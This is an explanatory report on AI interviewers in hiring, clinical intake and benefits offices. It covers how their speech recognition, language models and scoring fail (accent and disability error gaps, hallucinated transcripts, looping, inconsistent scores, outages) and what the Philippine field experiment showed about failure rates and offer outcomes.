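# AI systems that interview people for jobs, care and benefits, and how they should handle their own failures

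## What an AI interviewer does and why its failures matter

An AI interviewer is software that questions a person, in speech or text, and adapts its questions to the answers. Employers use it to screen job candidates, clinics use it to take a patient's history before an appointment, and some government benefits offices use simpler versions to collect routine information. The applicant is the job candidate, patient or claimant who answers the questions. The operator is the organisation that uses the software and acts on the result.

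AI interviewers are new and easy to confuse with one another. Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co, told SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, in July 2026 that they "all look similar at a distance" but are fundamentally different. Some vendors want to automate most of the hiring process, while others sell only the interview.

### Collecting, scoring and deciding

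Every interview involves collecting answers, scoring them, and deciding what happens to the applicant. Software can do one of these tasks and leave the rest to people, but talk of "AI interviews" tends to treat them as one. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied a recruitment firm in the Philippines whose voice agent only collected answers, while human recruiters reviewed the interviews, scored them and chose whom to hire.

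Other systems also score the people they interview. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the paper's authors work. It talks with the applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, asking an opening question about each skill the job requires and generating follow-ups on the spot. A language model then rates the applicant on each skill, from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", and the platform adds an overall score from 0 to 100. Human recruiters use these ratings to draw up a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviews the people on it and chooses whom to hire.

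Letting software make the final decision is a much bigger step. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, examined 40 representative works on AI recruitment and found none that established it was safe. In practice, a score can become a decision without anyone planning it. In one of the experiments by Aka and colleagues, recruiters received thousands of applications and could save time by looking mainly at people who had finished the AI interview and cleared the platform's pass mark. A recruiter who works that way leaves the decision about applicants below the mark to the software.

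The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, has found something similar in automated recruitment generally. It gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its key finding, quoted by the legal publisher Chambers, was that many employers who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions, with no meaningful human involvement. ICO guidance does not count an automatic rejection as a decision if it comes from a yes-or-no filter question, such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the country. But an applicant whose "yes" was recorded as a "no" would still be rejected.

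A recorded one-way interview differs from all of these. The applicant records answers to set questions on a website, with no interviewer present, and a person or a program assesses the recordings later. The questions don't adapt to the answers, so this is not an AI interviewer even when AI does the scoring. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) separated scoring from interviewing by having both professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same recorded interviews. They also found that applicants dislike the format. A one-way interview cut the share who continued with their application by about 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview with a person. Surveys often count both one-way interviews and live conversations with software as "AI interviews", but findings about the first are weak evidence of how people respond to the second.

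Recorded and live interviews also fail differently. Software can process a recording long after the applicant has gone, so a fault may show up only in the score. In a live interview, everything has to work while the applicant waits, so more can go wrong, but there is also a chance to fix it.

Software that only assists a human interviewer is also a separate category. It may rank CVs before the interview or summarise the conversation afterwards, as a British Home Office tool does for asylum interviews conducted by officials. A bad summary can do serious harm, but a person was there who could ask again when an answer made no sense.

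### One answer on its way through the system

Suppose a voice interviewer asks someone applying for a customer service job about night shifts. The candidate replies, "I left the call centre in March, and I have not worked nights since then, but I would be willing."

Speech recognition comes first. In the system Jabarian and Henkel describe, it breaks the sound wave into phonetic units and then infers the most likely sequence of words. Its mistakes therefore often read as good English. If it misses the "not" in "I have not worked nights since March", the transcript still makes sense, but the candidate appears to have worked nights since March.

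A large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, takes this text and generates the next question within limits the operator sets. In the Philippine firm, the voice agent followed the same guide as the human recruiters, with up to 14 topics in a fixed order and room for follow-ups. When the "not" is lost, the model may ask which night shifts the candidate works now, and the candidate will probably notice and correct the error. If the model moves on to salary instead, the error stays in the record.

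Speech synthesis then turns the question into sound. It works out the pronunciation, sets the stress, intonation and pace, and generates a voice. Latency is the delay between the end of the candidate's answer and the start of this reply. When the components run one after another, their delays add up, so one slow component delays the whole reply. Jabarian and Henkel warn that long delays interrupt the conversation and may make the applicant less comfortable and more stressed. A text chat avoids the errors of speech recognition and speech synthesis because it uses neither, but applicants can make typing errors.

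The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number the person spoke. The candidate's answer has 20 words and the software dropped one, so the rate is only 5%, even though the omission reverses the candidate's work history in the transcript. Dropping "the" would have given the same rate without changing the meaning. The measure also requires a correct transcript for comparison, normally made by a person, so it isn't readily available during the interview.

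After the conversation, some systems summarize the transcript and some score it. The interview record consists of the transcript, any summary or score, the audio and the system's logs. At micro1, the model that rates skills uses the transcript and the results of any coding task, so a wrong word in the transcript can affect the rating. Recruiters in the Philippine firm had the audio as well as the text and could have heard the "not" that was missing from the text. Micro1 gives recruiters a link to the video and the full transcript, but Aka and colleagues note that recruiters typically do not use it.

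### Where AI interviewers are in use

Hiring is by far the largest use of AI interviewers. In a 2026 poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, 52% of employers already used structured AI interviews, and 73% either did or planned to within a year (Human Resources Director, *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge*, 2026). Greenhouse has a commercial interest in such numbers, but its surveys of job seekers point the same way. In one, 48% of 2,832 job seekers had taken an AI-led interview in the past year, though that figure includes recorded video that AI scores (Human Resources Director, *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation*, 2026). According to SHRM, adoption is strongest in frontline jobs, campus recruiting and early-career programmes, where one campaign draws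 hundreds or thousands of applicants. Hiring software always collects applicants' answers and often scores them, but a person usually makes the formal decision.

In clinics, the software mostly collects and summarises information. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's AMIE took patients' histories by text chat before primary care visits and gave the clinician a summary and the transcript. Commercial products work similarly. In Fierce Healthcare's *New startup Insight Health built AI agents for routine clinical tasks*, the company says its agent shortens the history-taking part of a specialist visit from 20 or 25 minutes to three or four, because the clinician only has to confirm a few things. That saving is the company's own estimate and depends on the clinician confirming the right things.

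Benefits offices have given software narrower tasks. The Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo on the main American food aid programme, lists existing state uses. Arizona has a voice agent that asks callers the questions on a periodic report form and converts their replies to text. Kentucky's agent records the answers and a telephone signature, then processes the report automatically if nothing in the household has changed. A caseworker takes over when there are changes or gaps. These agents mostly follow a form, so they barely count as interviewers, and states need the agency's approval before they introduce AI that goes further. Even so, an error by Kentucky's agent could affect a decision. If it mistook a reported change for "no change", the report could go through without a caseworker seeing it.

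Elsewhere the software does even less of the interviewing. A health plan in Kern County, California, uses a voice agent called Angelica to remind members to renew Medi-Cal, the state's health coverage for people on low incomes. Angelica had made more than 800,000 calls by August 2026, according to KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*. Angelica explains the process and books appointments, plan staff check the paperwork, and only county officials decide who is eligible. New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information at the start of an unemployment claim, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*.

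### Why a fault costs more than in customer service

Much of this technology also answers customer calls. Fireflies, for example, sells voice agents for job screening, sales and support (Stan, 2026, *Fireflies launches Voice Agents for screening, sales and support calls*). A customer can usually tell when a call has gone wrong, because the refund never arrives or the booking is for the wrong day. They can then call again. But the results of an interview go to the operator, and the applicant may never see them.

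A second chance is also harder to get. Only one application in 20 reaches an interview, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026); the head of Greenhouse puts it at three in 100. On those figures, an applicant who loses an interview to a fault has lost what takes roughly 20 to 33 applications to get. This argument is weaker where an employer invites everybody, as Aka and colleagues did with all 4,323 applicants in one of their experiments. Each interview or repeat then costs the operator little, but the applicant still has to know that something went wrong and ask for another interview.

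Applicants often have no way to tell that an AI interviewer has failed. Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* (2026) reported that 51% of American job seekers who had completed an AI interview had received no outcome: 38% never heard back and 13% were still waiting. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the survey had no comparable figure for human interviewers, who also leave people without a reply, so the number does not show that AI made things worse. But an applicant whose answers were lost and one who was not good enough may both hear nothing.

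People who suspect a fault in an AI interviewer have reasons to keep quiet. A candidate may worry that a complaint will sound like an excuse, and a claimant depends on the same office for next month's money. This is an inference from their position, and it would be worth measuring.

Worst of all, the operator may blame the applicant for the machine's error. About 75% of the people Aka and colleagues invited did not complete the AI interview, and the researchers took completion as a sign of motivation to find a job. They had some evidence for this, since five months later 16% of those who had not completed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who had completed it and failed. They may well be right on average, but an applicant whose connection dropped halfway would look the same as one who lost interest.

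The skill ratings carry the same risk. "Not Familiar" means that the applicant demonstrated no proficiency, so a competent applicant could get that rating because speech recognition lost their answer. An independent expert who assessed 60 recorded interviews agreed with the software on 96.1% of these classifications, so such errors are probably uncommon on that platform. But a competent applicant who was misrated would have a hard time proving it without the recording.

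Human interviews have problems too. In the Greenhouse survey of 2,832 job seekers, according to Human Resources Director, 90% named at least one problem with their most recent human interview, most often that the interviewer had judged them on first impressions. Fairly similar shares said each format let them show their skills, at 76% for the human interview and 68% to 71% for the AI formats. Faults in AI interviews matter even if those interviews are no worse on average, because an applicant can answer well, have the system lose the answer, and be blamed for it.

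### Visible and silent failures

A visible failure is one the applicant can notice. In sample calls that Kern County's health plan gave to KFF Health News, Angelica paused suddenly more than once when it and the patient talked over each other. Such a pause is awkward, but the patient can tell something is wrong and can repeat the sentence, ask for a person or hang up.

A silent failure is one the applicant cannot notice, like the missing "not" in the answer about night shifts. The voice sounds normal, the next question is sensible, and the candidate leaves the call thinking it went well. Even a small error of this kind can be expensive in benefits work. Axios notes that people can lose benefits they qualify for if their income is slightly misstated on different aid applications.

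Both terms describe the applicant's side of the conversation, but the operator's side can look quite different. A transcript that contains only words will not show a ten-second silence, or that the applicant stopped mid-sentence because the software had started talking. A recruiter who reads it later sees a broken answer and, unaware of the fault the applicant noticed, may conclude that the applicant communicates badly.

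## Where an AI interview breaks down

An AI interviewer can fail at any step between the applicant's answer and the operator's file. Early faults tend to do the most damage because every later step builds on them.

### Mishearing the answer

Speech recognition is very accurate on clear recordings of people reading aloud, but interviews are harder to transcribe. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a paper on AI voice interviewers for research surveys, puts the word error rate of the best systems at around 5% for English, but about 10.9% on average when they transcribe live. In a 200-word answer, that means about 22 wrong words instead of 10. The software can check a doubtful word against a list if the question has a fixed set of possible replies, but not if it asks an open question, such as one about a difficult customer.

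Noise and echo add errors to speech recognition. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's publicly available speech recognition model. The large-v3 version got 3.5% of words wrong in clean recordings of people reading English, 31.8% in real Malaysian speech with no added noise, where speakers often switch languages mid-sentence, and 34.5% in speech mixed with noise. Noise therefore probably explains only a small part of the difference between the first and last figures. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* cites tests in which echo raised Whisper's word error rate by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on model size.

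People struggle with noise too. The same paper cites a comparison in which large-v3 recognized speech better than native listeners in most kinds of noise, and about as well in pub noise. But a human interviewer who misses a word usually notices and asks again. Speech recognition normally returns its best guess, so the error often goes unnoticed.

A nervous applicant's hesitations probably matter less than speech recognition software's low accuracy on them suggests. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) counted between 31 and 111 interruptions, repetitions and "ums" in five-minute samples from 13 speakers. The software got only 30–56% of interrupted or repeated words right, yet the speaker who hesitated most had a fairly average number of errors overall. Some errors are harmless, since losing the second "I" in "I, I worked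 there" doesn't change the meaning.

### Accents and dialects

The best-known evidence on race is from 2020, when Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems on thousands of short audio samples. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the systems got at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the samples from Black speakers and in fewer than 2% of those from white speakers.

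Those systems are long out of date, but speech recognition still makes more errors for some racial groups than for others. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared services from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for Black speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Chicano speakers. The choice of service mattered at least as much. Amazon's rate for Chicano speakers was 13%, lower than Apple's 14% for white speakers. An operator could therefore reduce errors for everyone by choosing a better service, but this would not close the gap, since Amazon's rate for white speakers was 7%.

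Newer systems have not consistently narrowed the gap between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it had started to widen again with the latest releases.

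Choosing the worst accent makes the gap as large as possible, but most of the recordings were of people reading aloud, which is easier than answering questions. Some of the latest systems had a gap of about 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech. Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test. Of 61 evaluations that developers reported for these systems, only 12 considered accent diversity. A developer would soon notice if a new system got worse at American English, but could easily miss a decline elsewhere.

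The best evidence on whether these errors change who gets the job is reassuring. *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection* (Hickman, Langer and colleagues, 2024) used two samples of mock video interviews, 1,014 and 414, with one human and four automatic transcripts of each interview. The commercial services' accuracy differed significantly by first language, race and sex in nearly every comparison. But when the researchers trained models to score the interviews from the different transcripts, the errors did not lead to meaningful bias in the scores.

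One likely reason is that the score draws on a whole answer, so a few wrong words make little difference. This wouldn't protect an applicant whose answer depends on one date, one medicine or the word "not". A group average is also a poor guide to what happens to one person whose transcript came out badly. Hickman and colleagues trained their models on the transcripts they scored, while many newer products ask a general language model for a rating.

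### Speech disabilities

For some disabled applicants, speech recognition errors are far too frequent to cancel out. Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, tested services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI on 24 deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers and nine hearing speakers. The average word error rate was 5.0% for the hearing speakers and 52.6% for the deaf or hard-of-hearing speakers. Within the latter group, it was 70.2% for those who mainly used sign language and 19.7% for those who only spoke.

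*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025. The test used eight speakers with dysarthria, in which a neurological condition affects the muscles used for speech and can make speech slow or slurred. *Comparison of performance of automatic recognizers for stutters in speech* compared Whisper's output for stuttered speech with transcripts made by hand.

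| Speakers | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf or hard of hearing, high intelligibility | 9.5% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Deaf or hard of hearing, medium intelligibility | 46.6% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Deaf or hard of hearing, low intelligibility | 85.9% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Mild dysarthria | 1–8%, depending on the service | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Moderate dysarthria | 18–32% | Alsayegh and Masood |
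| Severe dysarthria | 52–69% | Alsayegh and Masood |
| Stuttering | 25% | *Comparison of performance of automatic recognizers for stutters in speech* |

An operator therefore can't predict much from a disability label alone about whether the software will work. Even among the four speakers with severe dysarthria, the average rate ranged from 49.3% to 77.5%. These speakers also wore head-mounted microphones, so a laptop microphone across a desk would probably do worse. Alsayegh and Masood left out anything shorter than three words, including "yes" and "no", the answers most needed on a benefits form.

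Some of the errors would look strange in an interview record. OpenAI's multimodal models, which take in audio directly, sometimes switched to another language when they transcribed severe dysarthria. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe the English word for word cut its error rate on this speech from 60.1% to 52.9%. Similar instructions did not consistently help Google's Gemini models and sometimes made them worse. Two other services returned nothing for a few utterances, but software can at least detect an empty answer easily.

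*What Counts as an Error?* (2026) warns that transcription systems may remove a stutter without notice and give only the words the speaker intended. Most job candidates who stutter would probably be glad of that, but a speech therapist who needed to know how severe the stutter was would lose the evidence.

When the system gets half the words wrong, the conversation soon stops making sense and the applicant is likely to notice. An error rate of 10% or 20% may be more dangerous, because the interview can carry on normally while the system misses facts.

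### Words nobody said

Speech recognition can also fail when nobody is speaking. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 42 recordings of silent rooms, and it wrote words for 61.9% of them. It did the same for 97% of music clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the same model produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. The rates depend heavily on the audio and on what counts as an error. If a lone full stop counts, Zolkepli's figure for silent rooms rises to 100%.

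The part of Whisper that writes the transcript is a language model guided by the sound. When the sound contains little usable information, the model writes text that is likely in general, such as "thank you for watching". It can also repeat the same words over and over, a fault that *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) calls looping.

As Zolkepli recounts, Koenecke and colleagues used the speech recognition model Whisper in 2024 to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and the rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful in some way, for example because they introduced violence.

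A 1% rate of invented text per clip can mean a much higher rate per interview. If an interview has 40 answers and each has an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about a third. This is only a rough illustration, since the clips were not interview answers and developers have since found ways to reduce the problem. But an applicant who pauses to think would normally not know that the system had added a sentence to the record.

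Developers often put a separate program in front of Whisper to check whether anyone is speaking. Retraining the model can also help, but it can make the model miss real speech. One version trained to write nothing during silence wrote words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for the original. An applicant whose whole answer was "yes" might then have no answer on record. Zolkepli's own retrained version did better on both measures, writing words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovering 82.7% of spoken phrases. Developers can therefore fix much of this, though applicants benefit only if the vendor uses the fix.

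### Interruptions and repeated questions

Many AI interviewers treat a pause as the end of an applicant's answer. A short wait before the system responds can cut off people who are still thinking, while a long one leaves a silence after every answer. Applicants who stutter or are working in a second language may need longer pauses than the designers allowed for. They will notice when they are interrupted, but someone reading the transcript may see only half a sentence.

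Privacy International, a British campaign group, tested the recruitment platform Talenteria in early 2026. Two of its staff played job candidates and gave scripted answers in 16 video interviews. In *Humanless Resources?*, the group reports that the interviewer sometimes said nothing until the candidate prompted it, and sometimes asked the same question twice in a row. Talenteria (2026) replied that it had since updated the engine that runs its live interviews, but it did not explain these faults.

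When an AI interviewer repeats a question, the candidate's answer may not have reached the language model, or the model may have received it and failed to use it. The candidate can't tell which, and has to choose between repeating the answer and adding something new. Privacy International could not tell whether the first answer, the second or both would count towards the score. A candidate who sounds awkward the second time could lose marks because of a software fault.

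### "Vertical bar Pilates"

In May 2025 Kendiana Colin, a 20-year-old student at Ohio State, had an interview for a part-time front-desk job at StretchLab, a chain of fitness studios. The interviewer was "Alex", an avatar made by the startup Apriora. Colin posted a 25-second recording on TikTok. In it, Alex says "vertical bar Pilates" 14 times in a row, according to 404 Media's *Watch an AI-Generated Recruiter Make a Job Interview Even Worse*.

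The recording is good evidence of the loop, but only Colin's account covers what happened before it. She told Gazetteer SF (*College student's job interview goes TikTok-viral as 'creepy' AI interviewer goes haywire*, 2025) that Alex had already said the phrase several times and then paused. She guessed that the question was about Pilates and answered that she had never done it but had played sports in high school. Alex apologised and said it had meant to ask when she was available. She answered that too, and the loop started again. Futurism reported that Colin also said she had done nothing to cause it.

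Neither company immediately answered Gazetteer SF, and Apriora did not respond to 404 Media either, so the cause is unknown. In the video, the live transcript on Colin's screen repeatedly shows "Pilates|". The last character is called a "vertical bar", so the voice was probably reading out a stray symbol. If so, the speech synthesis worked as designed, and the fault was in the text it received, either from the language model or from the job details the system had loaded.

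This failure was easy to see, but it could still leave a misleading record. Alex was supposed to ask about availability, and Colin's first reply was about high-school sports. A summary that paired the intended question with that reply would make her look evasive or confused.

### Failing to end the call

A language model normally replies to whatever it receives, even a goodbye. Ending the call takes a separate command, and a system that doesn't issue it will keep talking.

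A video from October 2026 seems to show an AI interview breaking down, but it is best treated as a sketch. In it, Graham, a comedian who posts as graham.zip, joins a call with "Pat", an AI recruiter for a company called Brightwell Home, and brings an AI representative, "Victor". By the end, the two programs are exchanging goodbyes for nearly a minute, according to Scoop Upworthy's *Man realized his interviewer was an AI bot* (2026), which treats the call as a real job application that Graham later withdrew. Bored Panda's *Man's Clever Trick After Realizing His Job Interviewer Was AI Sparks Fears* instead describes him as "staging" the interview and says that his job was part of a scenario he had set up. The video suggests that two voice agents can get stuck, but it is not evidence about any employer's product.

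A less obvious fault appears earlier in the video. Victor says that Graham manages four employees and two contractors, and Graham interrupts to say that he manages nobody. Victor accepts the correction but then credits Graham with leading a major rebrand. Pat praises the achievement and moves on to salary. If a real AI interviewer did the same, the record would contain both a claim and good reason to doubt it, and a short summary might keep only the claim.

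### Accepting nonsense

The same performer, Graham, had posted another interview in September 2026, with an avatar called "Dana Whitfield". He introduced himself as "Chick Bongo", claimed "six years of sprucewood", and said that "every pharmacist is a hallway". The avatar congratulated him on his "significant tenure" and said it would be in touch about next steps. Tech Times UK's *AI Recruiter Falls for 'Chick Bongo' and 'Raccoon Protocols'* (2026) treats the interview as genuine but names no employer or vendor, and says the outcome of the application is unclear. Graham staged the October call, so he may have staged this one too.

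Even if the clip is genuine, it shows only the conversation. The reply was polite, but a separate scoring model could still have given Chick Bongo no points. Older evidence bears more directly on scoring. According to *Inhuman Resources*, MIT Technology Review found that tools from MyInterview and Curious Thing gave high marks for English to mock candidates who had spoken German. Those tools predate today's language models, so the finding shows what can go wrong but is weak evidence about current products.

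Few real applicants will give nonsensical answers, but speech recognition can garble a sensible one, and that puts the applicant at risk. A human interviewer would ask what the applicant meant, but an AI interviewer that politely builds on whatever it receives won't. Its confident summary can then make the garbled answer look like something the applicant really said.

Software can also reject a good answer because its wording differs from the expected answer. In an application form on Talenteria, Privacy International asked which programming languages the candidate knew, and gave "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. The test candidate listed Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, among others. The software gave this one star out of four and marked it "No match", though it included three of the five expected languages (JS is short for Javascript). Talenteria said such questions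 were meant for strict requirements, such as a licence or the right to work in a country. Privacy International saw no such guidance on the page where it set up the question.

### The same answer, two scores

Privacy International also used its scripted interviews to check whether Talenteria scored the same answers consistently, and found that it didn't. For a legal officer's job, scores for the same script ranged from 4.9 to 6.0 out of 10. With a pass mark of 5.5, some attempts would have passed and others failed.

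This test doesn't isolate the scoring model. Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) explains that the software generated new follow-up questions in each interview, and that the candidates answered all of them by saying they would have to get back to it. Some interviews also had glitches, and speech recognition may have transcribed the same words differently. But when Privacy International submitted an identical CV to identical legal officer listings, with no conversation, the scores still ranged from 5.5 to 7.23, so at least some of the variation probably came from the scoring itself.

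Talenteria accepted that its scores "may involve some variability" and pointed out that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. That's fair, and recruiters can now replace the software's score with their own. However, a recruiter who sees 4.9 has no reason to suspect that the same CV might have scored 6.0 on another run.

Candidates with the same score can still get different results. Privacy International told the platform to reject every CV that scored below 6. The platform rejected two candidates for a technologist's job who had scored 2.83, but did not reject others with the same score. The group suspected a technical fault.

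### Outages and model changes

Most AI interviewers depend on other companies' services. Talenteria, for instance, uses OpenAI's models to analyse and score applicants. If a supplier fails during an interview, the applicant will probably notice a long silence or a dropped call, while the operator may see only an unfinished interview. A second supplier helps, but it may fail at the same time as the first. Tech Times UK has reported an outage that took down ChatGPT, Claude and Grok together.

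Applicants are much less likely to notice a model change. After the Privacy International tests, Talenteria said that it had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family and changed its scoring logic. It releases a new version about once a month, and some customers can connect their own OpenAI account and choose among the supported models. Two people who apply for the same job a few weeks apart could therefore be assessed by different software, and so could two people who apply to different employers through the same platform, even though their scores would look comparable.

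The supplier can also change a model without the vendor doing anything. Alsayegh and Masood warn that providers periodically revise commercial speech services without version guarantees, and advise people to check a service's current performance before relying on it. Unless the logs record which version handled each interview, it may be impossible to work out later why scores shifted.

Newer software is usually better on average, but it can be much worse for some applicants. Metzger and colleagues compared a version of Whisper with MMS, a later system from Meta that covers over a thousand languages. On one set of recordings, MMS's word error rate was 65 points higher than Whisper's for English spoken with an Nkore accent, from Uganda. The increase for American English was considerably smaller. An employer that switched to MMS for its range of languages, and tested it only on American staff,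 could have made its interviews almost useless for applicants with Nkore accents without noticing.

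## How often AI interviews fail in practice

The best figures on how often AI interviews fail come from the Philippine recruitment firm that Jabarian and Henkel studied. The software broke down in about 7% of the AI interviews with a transcript. Even so, applicants sent to the AI interviewer were more likely to get a job offer than applicants sent to a human.

### The Philippine experiment

The firm, PSG Global Solutions, recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies. It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer called Anna and 13,557 to a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a separate test of language and reasoning, so the experiment did not test how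 well AI scores people.

In the AI group, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, a relative gain of 12%. The AI group was also more likely to start the job (6.62% against 5.63%, a gain of 18%) and to still be there a month later (5.42% against 4.62%, a gain of 17%). Each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2026 revision by Jabarian and Henkel reports the same 12% gain in offers and no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

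One likely reason is that Anna asked about more topics. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics from the firm's guide, compared with a quarter of the human interviews. Recruiters also scored Anna's interviews slightly higher than their own, at 2.01 against 1.90 out of 3, though they may have been more generous to people they had not spoken to. Still, the extra offers don't seem to have gone to worse candidates. Of those who accepted an offer, 60% in the AI group were still employed after a month, compared with 57% in the human group.

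PSG supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

### Crashes, bad lines and refusals

The failure rates come from transcripts, which a language model sorted into ten types by how the interview went. Jabarian and Henkel had about 27,300 transcripts from the AI group, or 68% of the applications assigned to it. They had only 1,891 from the human group, or 14%, so the human figures are less reliable. The table combines three types in which the interviewer ended the call because the applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough to the office.

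| How the interview went | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Full interview, at least eight topics | 42% | 39% |
| AI system crashed, stalled or stopped replying | 7% | 0% |
| Phone or connection failure | 11% | 10% |
| Applicant refused to talk to an AI | 5% | 0% |
| Interviewer ended it over a job requirement | 7% | 25% |
| Applicant disengaged or unresponsive | 12% | 7% |
| Applicant unavailable | 14% | 9% |
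| Other | 1% | 11% |

Technical faults ended 18% of the AI interviews and 10% of the human ones. Most of the faults in the AI interviews were ordinary phone problems, which human recruiters had almost as often. Faults in the AI software ended 7% of the AI interviews, or roughly 1,900.

This count is probably too low, because it includes only failures that show up in a transcript as a breakdown and misses silent ones, such as a dropped "not". Some applicants in the "disengaged" group may also have been affected by a fault, since anyone the software could not hear would look unresponsive in the transcript.

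Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, an account of the experiment from the business school where Jabarian works, gives different figures, 8% for system failures and 3.2% for refusals, and does not explain the difference. The exact rates are uncertain, but in both versions the system failed in about one interview in 13.

The 5% refusal rate is harder to interpret because it counts only people who said they did not want to continue after Anna introduced itself as an AI. They had received the same invitation as the human group, so they did not know this beforehand. Anyone who made an excuse or hung up would be in another row of the table. Among applicants who were free to choose, 22% picked the human recruiter, far more than the 5% who refused the AI outright.

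The main text of the 2025 paper does not cover what happened to applicants whose calls crashed or who refused. Normally, applicants had to complete the interview and then take the test before a recruiter would consider an offer. Unless the firm called them back, applicants who had not completed the interview had probably lost their chance. Some may have applied again, as 8% of all applicants did during the experiment.

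The paper's cost estimates assume a human interview after every crash, but they don't show what the firm actually did. In the low-wage estimates, a human interview costs $2.48 and an AI interview as little as $1.30. Replacing the 7% that crashed with human interviews would add about 17 cents to the cost of each AI interview, so an operator with similar costs can't easily argue that second interviews are too expensive.

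### Why a better average can hide the failures

Jabarian and Henkel used an intention-to-treat comparison, which includes everyone assigned to each interviewer, whether or not the interview worked. An applicant whose call crashed and who never got an offer still counts in the AI group, so the group's 9.73% offer rate already reflects these failures.

Comparing only the people who finished would have overstated the AI interviewer's advantage. If 12% of the AI group either hit a crash or refused to continue, and none of them got an offer, leaving them out would raise the group's offer rate from 9.73% to about 11.1% (9.73 / 0.88). The AI interviewer's advantage would then grow from 12% to 27% without any additional offers. The comparison would also be unfair because the AI group would exclude members who objected to AI, while the human group would still include people with the same objection.

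But including the failures in an average does not undo the harm to the people affected. At the rates in the experiment, 10,000 applicants would receive 973 offers if an AI interviewed them and 870 if human recruiters did. If the AI crashed in 700 of its interviews and the firm called nobody back, about 61 of those 700 people would lose an offer they would have received after an interview with a recruiter, based on the human group's rate. The other 9,300 would receive about 164 more offers than they would have with recruiters, so the total would still rise by 103.

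These numbers are only an illustration. The firm may have called some people back, and crashes may be more common among applicants with poor phones or bad connections. But the example shows why an operator needs to consider whether to use the software separately from how to handle its failures. The 103 extra offers are a good reason to use the software, but they don't justify leaving the 61 without another interview.

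The number of topics covered also suggests that results were uneven. Anna's median interview covered nine topics, but the mean was 6.78, so a large group of interviews must have ended after very few. For human recruiters, the median was 5 and the mean 5.53. The 2026 revision describes AI-led interviews as more structured and consistent than human ones. That is probably true of interviews that got properly under way, but an applicant's chance of getting that far also matters.

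### Applicants who never finish

A crash can only affect someone who has started the interview, and in other hiring experiments many applicants never started or never finished. The first four rows below cover applicants for American technology jobs, whom Avery and colleagues randomly assigned to different next steps. The last row comes from the recruitment platform that Aka and colleagues studied.

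| What the applicant had to do | Share who did it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 85% | Avery and colleagues |
| Take a live online interview with a person | 68% | Avery and colleagues |
| Record spoken answers for people to score | 44% | Avery and colleagues |
| Record video answers for AI to score | about 36% | Avery and colleagues |
| Talk to an AI interviewer for 30–40 minutes | about 25% | Aka and colleagues |

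The live interview group had only 94 people, so the 68% figure is fairly imprecise. In the recorded formats, which had far larger groups, telling applicants that AI would score their answers lowered completion by about three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered it by six points. Applicants seem to have disliked recording answers with nobody there more than being scored by software.

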